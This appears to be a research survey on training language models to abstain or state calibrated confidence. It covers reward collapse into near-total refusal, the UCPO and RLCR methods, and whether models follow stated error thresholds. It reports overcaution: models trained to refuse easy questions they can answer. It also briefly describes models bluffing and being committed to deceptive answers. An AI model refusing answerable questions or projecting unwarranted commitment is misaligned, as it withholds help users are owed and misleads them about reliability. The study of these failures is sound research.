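Once the model refuses nearly everything, two possible corrections weaken for the same reason. One is continued training, which could in principle teach the model to answer easy questions again. The other is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which seems like it should pull the model back.

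Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question, and $v$ the log-odds of answering, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. The original model's log-odds are $v_0$, an answer has probability $q$ of being right, a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull toward the original model. If $J$ is the expected score minus the penalty for moving away, then for one question

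$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = p(1-p)\,\Big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda \;-\; \beta\,(v-v_0)\Big].$$

This derivative, the gradient, gives the direction and strength of the push on $v$. The first part of the bracket is the expected score of an answer, which is positive above the confidence threshold and negative below it. The last part pulls the model back toward its starting point, more strongly the further it has moved. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both parts, and it falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time. A model that almost never answers rarely earns points for a right answer, so training has little to reinforce.

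The pull back is also weak overall. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, the standard penalty for never answering is about 2.1 units before it is multiplied by $\beta$. Typical values of $\beta$ lie between 0.001 and 0.05, so the penalty subtracts at most about 0.1 points, while never answering adds about 2 in the example. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and depends on the order in which they are compared. In the reverse order, the penalty for never answering would be infinite, but standard training doesn't use that order.

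The reward's distance from zero shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. The proof assumes that the model uses a bounded signal to decide whether to answer, so it can only slowly learn a strong distinction between easy and hard questions. It can eventually learn this distinction and start answering again, but this may happen long after a developer would have stopped training.

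### How normalization can replace the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also change the threshold the designer chose. Take a group of eight in which seven replies abstain and one answers:

| The one answer | Reward | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, penalty 1 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, penalty 4.5 | −4.5 | −0.56 | 1.49 | −2.65 |

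The larger penalty also increases the standard deviation, which cancels the penalty's effect. A wrong answer then counts as much as a right one, as if the penalty were 1, and the effective threshold falls from 82% to 50%. If 60% of the answers to a question are right, each answer loses 1.2 points on average under the designed rule, yet training makes those answers more likely.

This happens only when answers are rare, fewer than about one per group. When they are more common, the designed threshold still determines whether training encourages them. On questions with a 50% to 82% chance of a right answer, training therefore encourages answers when they are rare and discourages them when they are common. If each question had its own parameters, the model would end up giving roughly one answer per group, so group size would determine how often it abstained.

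### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia with a penalty of 4.5. On about 80% of the questions, the model was right 15–35% of the time, and on the rest it was right at least 90% of the time. Each reply had to start with one of two words, one meaning "answer" and the other "refuse". The training method did not divide by the standard deviation, so the change of threshold can't explain the results.

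On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94–97% of these questions right, so it had not forgotten the answers.

As a control, the team repeated the training with the same random numbers but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, keeping the pull toward the original model. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout all three runs, so training on hard questions had taught the model to refuse easy ones. As predicted, at the end of the main training, the reward gradient on a test batch was zero and the gradient toward the original model was below $2\times10^{-10}$. In the control, the reward gradient was 108.

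The team ran the larger Qwen2.5-7B only once. With refusal as an option, it answered only about half of the easy questions even before training. Its median probability of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the median recovered to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many of the easy questions. None of the smaller models recovered in 8,000 steps. A developer therefore can't count on recovery within an ordinary training run.

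These experiments use a single model family, short factual questions and a mix of questions chosen so that answering everything earns less reward than abstaining. They also force the model to choose between answering and refusing at the first word, whereas in ordinary use it may reason first and refuse in its own words. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, provide some evidence without that forced choice. They trained a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on school mathematics with a reward of 0 for "I don't know". It got 70% of the training problems right when it answered, so answering everything would earn the same average reward as always abstaining if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 2.3. At a penalty of about 9, in two runs, the model ended up answering at most 3% of problems. At about 3, in one run, it kept answering. They suggest that a model can keep answering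 under a slightly too harsh penalty if its accuracy improves before it stops answering, an explanation they tested mainly on logic puzzles.

Forced answers show that a collapsed model can still answer, but not that it can still tell which answers are right. The logic puzzles offer indirect evidence that a model can retain such information even after its replies stop depending on it. In each puzzle, the model had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded an unproved "yes". Ten models ended up answering yes to nearly every puzzle, yet a probe fitted before this training still separated the true cases from the false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The evidence is indirect because reading a puzzle is different from judging one's own memory, and because these models bluffed instead of abstaining.

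A model that refuses every question has an error rate of zero, but its refusals can't be used to measure its self-knowledge. Their AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, however well the model's internal state separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL and TIAR both reduced wrong answers without making models refuse everything. Che and colleagues point out that both methods use a penalty of 1, so normalization doesn't change their threshold. They also suggest that, on the training data, answering every question may have earned at least as much reward as abstaining.

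The published results support the second explanation when the model has search documents. Wei and colleagues report that, with documents, the version of Llama that answered almost everything got 60.3% of CRAG questions right and 39.5% wrong, a gain of about 0.2 points per question. From memory, it got 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong, a loss of about 0.14 points per question, yet TruthRL's Llama still answered 55% of the questions. The data mix therefore doesn't explain why the model kept answering from memory, unless the training questions were easier than the test questions. Unlike in the example above, where the average loss was 2.36 points, the loss here was small and the model wrote its refusals freely, but no experiment has tested which difference matters.

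A penalty of 1 isn't always safe either. When AA-Omniscience launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Che and colleagues calculate that training the others on such questions would initially push them toward refusal. They assume each model refuses whenever its confidence falls below a sharp threshold, which real models may not do.

### Why abstention rates drift

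In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the same instability in ordinary GRPO. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for an abstention. Qwen3-8B, which was already strong at mathematics, almost never abstained. Llama-3.1-8B was much weaker, and when an abstention earned 0.5 or more, its abstention rate rose to 100% during training.

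Zeng and colleagues attribute both outcomes to a fixed reward that doesn't adapt to the model's ability. An abstention has a positive advantage only if the share of right answers among the other attempts in its group is below the abstention reward. Zeng and colleagues treat the loss of this advantage in strong models as a bias, but it is partly the intended effect of the confidence threshold. For example, if abstaining earns 0.8, a model that gets a question right 90% of the time should answer it.

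The problem is more serious in weak models. When a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the size of the abstention reward makes no difference, which is the flaw in GRPO that He and colleagues describe. Lowering the reward therefore does little to slow the drift toward abstention when right answers are rare. As abstentions become more common, their combined influence on training grows until they make up about half of the replies.

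UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other. It then sets the advantage of an abstention to a multiple $\gamma$ of a right answer's advantage, with

$$\gamma = \frac{P_w}{P_u+P_w}\,(1-P_u) \;-\; \frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w}\,P_u,$$

where $P_r$, $P_w$ and $P_u$ are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. When abstentions are rare, $\gamma$ is close to 1 and encourages them. When they dominate, it turns negative and discourages them. Training skips groups that lack either a right or a wrong answer.

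The next table gives Llama's results on MATH500, a set of competition problems, calculated from the published scores. The last column shows how many right answers would remain if the untrained model withheld the same number of answers at random.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right after random withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 54.2% | 0% | – |
| Fixed reward, 0.2 | 28.5% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 31.8% |
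| Fixed reward, 0.5 | 16.4% | 12.1% | 71.5% | 13.0% |
| Fixed reward, 0.8 | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% | 5.8% |
| UCPO | 45.3% | 29.0% | 25.7% | 34.0% |

With fixed rewards, Llama kept about as many right answers as it would have if it had withheld answers at random. With UCPO, it kept nearly all its right answers and removed almost half of the wrong ones. Adjusting $\gamma$ was essential, because without it Llama abstained on about 80% of questions in both mathematics and general multiple-choice tests.

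UCPO's refusals on the general tests were less well chosen. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only for correctness gave the right answer to 46% of the questions UCPO declined, compared with 73% of all questions.

UCPO also no longer ties the reward to a chosen confidence threshold. Under its formula, the reward stops pushing the abstention rate up or down when the model abstains about 22% of the time on questions where 90% of its answers are right, and about 72% of the time where only 10% are right. This prevents total refusal, but a careful model would almost always answer the first kind of question and refuse the second.

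Other methods try to prevent the drift toward refusing almost everything. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) bases the reward for refusing on how often the model could answer each question before abstention training, and adjusts that reward if the refusal rate moves too far from the expected one. Gao and colleagues train KARL in two stages, so that the model learns to answer before it learns when to abstain.

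### Training a confidence report instead

The repair that Che and colleagues propose removes abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is smallest on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. The developer applies the confidence threshold only when people use the model.

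Because the model always answers, its reward always depends on whether the answer is right. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the reported confidence $c$ is $2(q-c)$, where $q$ is the probability that the answer is right. This gradient is zero only when $c=q$, so it doesn't vanish just because confidence approaches zero.

The reward for correctness, $\alpha$, has to be large enough that a model can't gain by getting worse at hard questions. With $\alpha = 0$, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, but one that is always wrong and reports 0% scores a perfect 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the value used in the experiments, the same two models score 1.39 and 1. Che and colleagues show that any $\alpha$ above 1 always rewards greater accuracy.

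The repair prevented mass refusal. Before this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's reported confidence cleared the 82% threshold on only 47% of a set of questions that the model got right more than 90% of the time. Afterward, it cleared the threshold on 78–81% of them, while accuracy rose from about 43% to 69%. In the single 7B run, coverage reached 98% and accuracy reached 94%.

These results are much weaker evidence of better self-knowledge. The average squared error of the confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22 in the smaller model and ended at 0.05 in the larger one. Always reporting 69% confidence would give an error of 0.21 at 69% accuracy, and always reporting 94% would give an error of about 0.06 at 94% accuracy. If the accuracy and error figures cover the same questions, the models' reports were hardly more informative than those constants, and most of the improvement could have come from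 better answers.

A small linear component read each model's confidence from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had answered, rather than having the model state it in words. This readout limited how well the smaller model's threshold worked, but the two-step approach doesn't depend on that component. TAPS, a similar method from Zhang and colleagues, used a probe that could use the completed answer.

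## Does paying for accurate confidence improve self-knowledge more directly?

When training rewards abstention, a model only has to learn whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold. Under the ternary reward, for example, it should answer whether it is 55% or 95% sure. If it instead has to state a probability with every answer, and is rewarded for how accurate that probability is, it also benefits from telling those two cases apart. Che and colleagues proposed having models report probabilities this way to prevent mass refusal, but it might also improve self-knowledge more directly.

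### Why the best report is the true probability

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what actually happened. The rule is strictly proper if reporting the true probability gives a better expected score than any other report. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Suppose an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $c$. The penalty is $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

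$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the term $(c-q)^2$ depends on the stated confidence $c$, and it is zero only when $c$ equals $q$, the probability that the answer is right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90%, and 0.30 for stating 100%.

The remaining term, $q(1-q)$, is the reason that Che and colleagues also had to reward correctness. It is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model could otherwise avoid all penalties by giving nonsense answers with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, likewise combine the Brier penalty with a reward for correctness. Their method is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $Y=1$ for a right answer and $Y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward and its expected value are

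$$Y-(Y-c)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad q^2-(c-q)^2.$$

The best report is still $c=q$, and the expected reward now rises with $q$, so the model gains nothing by answering badly.

Accuracy depends on how heavily the Brier penalty is weighted against the reward for correctness. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with the Brier penalty alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. They also doubled the penalty while keeping the reward for correctness. The expected reward for honestly reporting confidence $q$ is then $q(2q-1)$, which is negative when $q$ is below 50%, so the model does better to answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence. With the doubled penalty, accuracy on questions with some of the evidence removed was 53% on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones,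 compared with 63% and 21% after training for correctness alone. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model stopped giving right answers. With the single penalty that RLCR uses, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness training.

RLCR's reward is also an average of abstention rewards. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a model that abstains whenever its stated confidence is below a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t-1$, which makes $t$ the break-even confidence. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward for a right answer is

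$$\int_0^c 1\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2c-c^2 = 1-(1-c)^2,$$

and the same calculation for a wrong answer gives $-c^2$. Those are exactly RLCR's rewards. The ternary reward trains a model to abstain at a threshold of 50%, while RLCR in effect trains it at every threshold at once.

### Calibration without self-knowledge

Most studies of trained confidence emphasize expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that states its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, like the 60% example from Yona and colleagues, has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5.

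The Brier score can also improve a lot without any gain in self-knowledge. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues report an average penalty of 0.37 after training for correctness alone and 0.21 after RLCR. A model with RLCR's accuracy that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have scored about 0.24. A model that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones could therefore have achieved more than four fifths of the improvement.

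### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and, separately, on 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed some of the supporting paragraphs that came with the HotpotQA questions. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then stated its confidence.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model that states confidence $c$ with $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. At 50% confidence, the model loses 0.69 either way. At 90%, it loses 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. This logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, because the slope of the expected reward, $q/c-(1-q)/(1-c)$, is zero only when $c$ equals $q$, the probability that the answer is right. The model answers first, and training then changes only how it states its confidence, so it can't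 raise its reward by answering worse. The team trained several small models this way on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models answered from memory.

The table shows results on the kind of question each model trained on. "Before" means the original model, except for Qwen2.5-7B with the Brier reward, where it means the version trained only for correctness. The last column gives the best AUROC among the other confidence signals the same team tested.

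| Model, reward and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC of stated confidence | Best other signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Brier, HotpotQA | 63% → 62% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Brier, mathematics | 73% → 73% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, log, TriviaQA | 63% → 63% | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, log, TriviaQA | 67% → 65% | 0.28 → 0.03 | 0.68 → 0.88 | 0.85 |
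| Qwen2.5-7B, log, TriviaQA | 52% → 53% | 0.36 → 0.13 | 0.58 → 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B, log, TriviaQA | 67% → 68% | 0.32 → 0.09 | 0.56 → 0.86 | 0.87 |

AUROC rose in every case, so the models did not simply learn to state their average accuracy. But stated confidence was a very poor signal before training, and most of the gain only made it about as good as signals already available. On HotpotQA, the probability that the correctness-trained model gave to the words of its answer separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. On mathematics, a second language model trained to judge the answers did much better than RLCR. On TriviaQA, the trained reports beat the best alternative by 0.02 to 0.04 for three of the four models. The best alternative was agreement between several answers for Llama-3-8B and a probe for each of the other three models, though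 the probes were tested on slightly different sets of answers.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues interpret their results similarly, arguing that a model's internal state already holds information about whether an answer is true and that their training enables the model to use it. That supports the incentive diagnosis more than the idea that training creates new self-knowledge. The small advantage on TriviaQA could reflect new self-knowledge, or training may have found a better way than a probe to read the same internal state.

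The reward improved calibration far more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they had the correctness-trained model write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

He and colleagues point out that a stated probability usually needs an external rule, such as a threshold, to determine whether the model answers or abstains. In a comparison by Mohamadi and colleagues, RLCR with a threshold did slightly worse than abstention training at similar coverage.

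### Why discrimination can lag behind

A model can only learn from the confidence values it produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that, before training, three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many of their answers were wrong. Training could therefore seldom reinforce low values, just as it can't reinforce abstentions that a model never produces.

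When the team trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise during training. The model mostly reported a few confidence values, and it changed how often it used each one until the average was about right. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, yet its average confidence was only 10% lower. The team's final results are more favorable than the training curve suggests, with RLCR's AUROC averaging 0.82 across eight mathematics tests, compared with 0.72 for the original model. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that confidence took only a handful of distinct values after training, and that right and wrong answers shared those values.

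Wang and colleagues address this by fine-tuning the model, before reinforcement learning, on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. This raised RLCR's AUROC on mathematics to 0.86. Without reinforcement learning, however, the same fine-tuning lowered calibration error on eight general-knowledge and reasoning tests from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's confidence became more realistic on average but less useful for choosing which answers to withhold, a loss that ECE does not measure.

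Stating a number may also be a poor way for a model to express what it can detect. Across 30 experimental settings, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) measured resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Agreement between sampled answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence but required about ten times as much computation.

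### New topics and larger models

If training teaches a general skill, it should also help with questions unlike those in the training data. In this table, "before" always means the original model.

| Model and training data | Tested on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Six other tests | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Five other tests | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
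| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | MedQA | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | SimpleQA | 0.82 → 0.46 | 0.56 → 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Eight general tests | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.66 → 0.69 |

Wu and colleagues' result with Qwen3-4B is the most striking, because training on mathematics improved the model's judgment of its answers to questions about obscure facts. The model got only 6% of the SimpleQA questions right both before and after training, so it had not learned the facts. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a transferable skill, but the model's calibration on SimpleQA, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was still very poor. Its ability to rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct transferred better.

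In all these cases, the trained model's stated confidence still had an AUROC of about 0.70 or less on new topics, at or below the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues found for ordinary confidence signals. But it did better than the alternatives that two of the teams tried. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that stated confidence scored 0.66 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while a probe fitted to TriviaQA scored 0.55. When Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, RLCR scored 0.68 on the other tests and the best alternative scored 0.60. These results are better evidence for a general improvement than those within the training domain, though neither team compared stated confidence on new topics with agreement between sampled answers, which is often the strongest signal. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues found a signal that did better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of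 0.73 against 0.70. It came from the critic, a network that learns to predict the reward during reinforcement learning.

Calibration and discrimination can also transfer separately. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to estimate the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. After training on two areas of biology, the model remained calibrated in a third but could no longer rank the hypotheses well. Ranking them takes knowledge of the field, so this failure may not show much about how well a model judges its own answers. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) found the reverse when models judged how far the available evidence settled a medical case. The ranking carried over to a second clinical dataset, but the stated confidence stayed close to the success rate in the training data.

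Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports better calibration in a 14-billion-parameter model, and Igoe and colleagues' model has 30 billion. Leading models may have less to gain from such training. Wu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-5 on SimpleQA, well above that of their own trained model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.56 on the same test. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) found AUROCs from 0.50 for the small Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6 across 33 models answering exam questions.

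### Confidence or commitment?

All of this assumes that a model's stated confidence is an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Kumaran's two-stage test, which challenges that assumption, had models rate their confidence before they learned that they could abstain. Across eight models, stated confidence was on average better at predicting the later decision to abstain than at predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher.

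This gap could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some cutoff. Its confidence would then predict its decisions perfectly, even if it were only a rough estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran examined the stated confidence of four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, and removed the part that the probability of the chosen option could explain. What remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to include a readiness to stand by an answer that is separate from the evidence for that answer.

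The argument assumes that the option's probability is a good measure of the model's evidence, which is doubtful for reasoning models. In four of the seven comparisons available for them, stated confidence predicted correctness better than that probability did. But the gap between predicting decisions and predicting correctness was about as large in these models as in the others.

Later work has mostly added to the challenge. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of multi-turn question answering, treats it as established that confidence can track commitment. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measured commitment and reported belief separately and found that fine-tuning on preferences made models more committed to their answers but changed their reported belief little. In 78% of comparisons, readers were more willing to follow the deceptive answer to which the model was more committed. Training on human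 preferences could therefore reward commitment whether or not the answer is right.

Kumaran likewise suggests that current training may shape confidence to regulate caution and style without tying it closely to correctness. A proper scoring rule ties confidence to correctness, and the rise in AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86 on TriviaQA suggests that this can work. But Kumaran tested existing models and did not compare the same model before and after calibration training. Repeating the two-stage test on a model trained with RLCR or the logarithmic reward would show whether its confidence had become a better estimate of correctness or still mainly predicted which answers it would stand by.

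## Do models follow a stated penalty for errors, or just the offer to abstain?

A model that can judge its own answers should be able to adjust its caution when asked. If its instructions raise the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 90%, it should answer fewer questions, starting by dropping the answers it was least sure of. If abstention is only a habit triggered by certain words in the prompt, it won't change with the threshold.

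Kalai and colleagues designed their open rubrics partly to check this. In their 2026 experiment, each question came with a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for an abstention, which makes $t$ the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 75%, for example, they told the model in the prompt to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%.

Suppose that a model's confidence in its answers doesn't depend on the threshold. It should then never answer a question at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one. Its score provides a second check. If the model answers a share $c$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of those right, its average score on the equivalent penalty scale, where always abstaining earns 0, is

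$$U_t = \frac{c\,(a-t)}{1-t}.$$

The score is positive only if the model's answers are right more often than $t$. A negative score means the model misjudged its answers, failed to apply the threshold, or both.

### Four leading models under stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues tested four models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at the two higher thresholds they would have scored better by abstaining every time. Moon quotes the scores for those two thresholds.

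| Model | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.75 | Score at 0.9 | Highest possible accuracy of its answers at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 77% |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the formula. GPT-5's score of −1.34 means that at most 77% of its answers were right when the rule required more than 90% confidence, and fewer if it abstained on any questions.

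Stating the rule did improve scores. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt left the penalty out and 0.18 when it stated the equivalent threshold of 0.5. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the two-answer remedy, which withholds an answer if a second attempt disagrees with it, improved all four models' scores further at every penalty. So the models could produce useful evidence about their answers that they did not fully use when deciding whether to abstain under the rule.

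The smaller GPT-5-mini responded much more strongly to an outright ban on abstaining. With no rule, it declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it declined 1.5% and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. About 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave with no rule, so it had originally chosen well which questions to decline. But the model can follow a ban without comparing its confidence with a number.

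### The effect of one added line

In a November 2026 study, Moon separated the offer to abstain from the threshold. Moon tested 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, made up of three versions from successive stages of post-training in each of four families. The prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, either alone or followed by an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often models abstained on 500 trivia questions. It also includes Qwen3-14B, one of eight further models.

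| Model | Added line | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | No | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| | Yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | No | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| | Yes | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| | Yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at a higher threshold.

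Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold's value did. At a threshold of 0.75, average abstention was 24% when the prompt expressed the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. It was 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and only told the model to say "I don't know" if it did not know.

Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but that does not explain the small effect of the higher threshold on four of the further models. They abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the added line, and the higher threshold raised those rates by at most 3.4 points. A model could also follow the rule and keep abstaining at the same high rate if it assigns nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. OLMo 3 may have done this with the added line.

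It can't explain what happened without the line. Models declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the final version of OLMo 3. No fixed level of confidence would produce those decisions. Moon notes that the stated threshold might itself change a model's confidence, and that some reversals could be noise.

A high abstention rate also doesn't mean the remaining answers are accurate. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, the final version of OLMo 3 abstained 88% of the time at a threshold of 0.75, and all 24 answers it gave were wrong.

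### Giving the model the probability

A model could ignore the threshold because it has no estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, or because it doesn't compare that estimate with the threshold. To separate these explanations, Moon supplied the likelihood. On 50 questions, the prompt gave the model its own earlier answer, the chance that the answer was correct (for example, 70%), and the scoring rule. The model then had to give that answer or abstain. At 70%, it should answer under a threshold of 0.5 and abstain under a threshold of 0.9.

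The main measure is based on how much less willing a model becomes to answer when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It takes the drop in cases where the rule calls for a different decision and subtracts the drop in cases where it doesn't. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 models averaged 0.037. The final version of OLMo 3 was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold was 0.5, and at 68% when it was 0.9. Its effective threshold therefore rose by 13 percentage points, about a third of the 40 points the rule required.

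A model that switched at the right thresholds could still score just 0.22 on this measure if it responded gradually. Two of the four families also gave about as much weight to their own P(True) estimate as to the supplied probability, so the experiment doesn't fully remove the influence of self-knowledge for them. But OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability, and its final version still scored only 0.09.

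When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, and the three versions of Tulu 3 scored 0.30 to 0.51. Some models can evidently compare a probability with a threshold when given only the numbers, but mostly fail to do so when their own answer is included.

### An "Unknown" option

An even smaller change, adding one answer option, can also produce many abstentions. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, first posted in July 2025 and since revised, researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave statements and a conclusion that was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the puzzles, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, from about 79% to 60%. Adding the same option to four-choice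 exam questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Replacing the abstention option "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by only 2.5 points on average and by at most 6.2. One model's output included the sentence "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty."

The team then took the puzzles on which the models had abstained and removed the third option. The models got about 66% of them right. Guessing would get 50%. If the models knew the answers to a share $\alpha$ of these puzzles and guessed the rest, then $\alpha + (1-\alpha)/2 = 0.66$, which makes $\alpha$ about 32%. The results varied widely, and GPT-5.4-nano got 52.5% right on one of the two puzzle sets, hardly better than guessing.

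The models also tended to abstain on the puzzles they found harder. Since they solved about 79% of all the puzzles without the third option, they must have been able to solve about 86% of the ones they still answered when they had it. That tendency corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.64.

The researchers argue that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention as well as expressing real uncertainty. Another explanation is that the models misread the logic. In these puzzles, "Unknown" can mean that the statements don't settle the question, and the models chose it 85.1% of the time on a separate set of puzzles where that was true. When the team asked the models why they had abstained on the solvable puzzles, their explanations cited the puzzle rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. A model that couldn't find a proof may have wrongly concluded that none existed, and so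 given "Unknown" as its answer to the puzzle rather than as an admission that it didn't know. This would also explain why "Cerulean" worked, because with "True" and "False" taken, a third option can only mean "neither".

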